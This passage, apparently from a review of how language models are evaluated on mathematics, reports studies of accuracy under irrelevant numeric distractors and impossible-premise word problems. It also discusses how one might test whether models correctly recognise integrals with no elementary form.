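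Researchers have also altered word problems, where a model can fail because of the language as well as the math. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, added irrelevant sentences containing numbers to school math problems. With the most sentences added, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 93.9% for OpenAI's o3 and from 63.5% to 12.0% for a small Gemma model. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, found that all four models tested, including o4-mini, did poorly on questions with an impossible premise because they calculated an answer instead of pointing out the problem.

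A language model, unlike the 2019 network, can reply that an integrand has no elementary integral, but the tests described here don't measure whether it does so for the right integrands. SymPy's differentiation check couldn't grade such a reply. A tester would need integrands that the Risch algorithm has shown to have no elementary integral, mixed with similar ones that have one.
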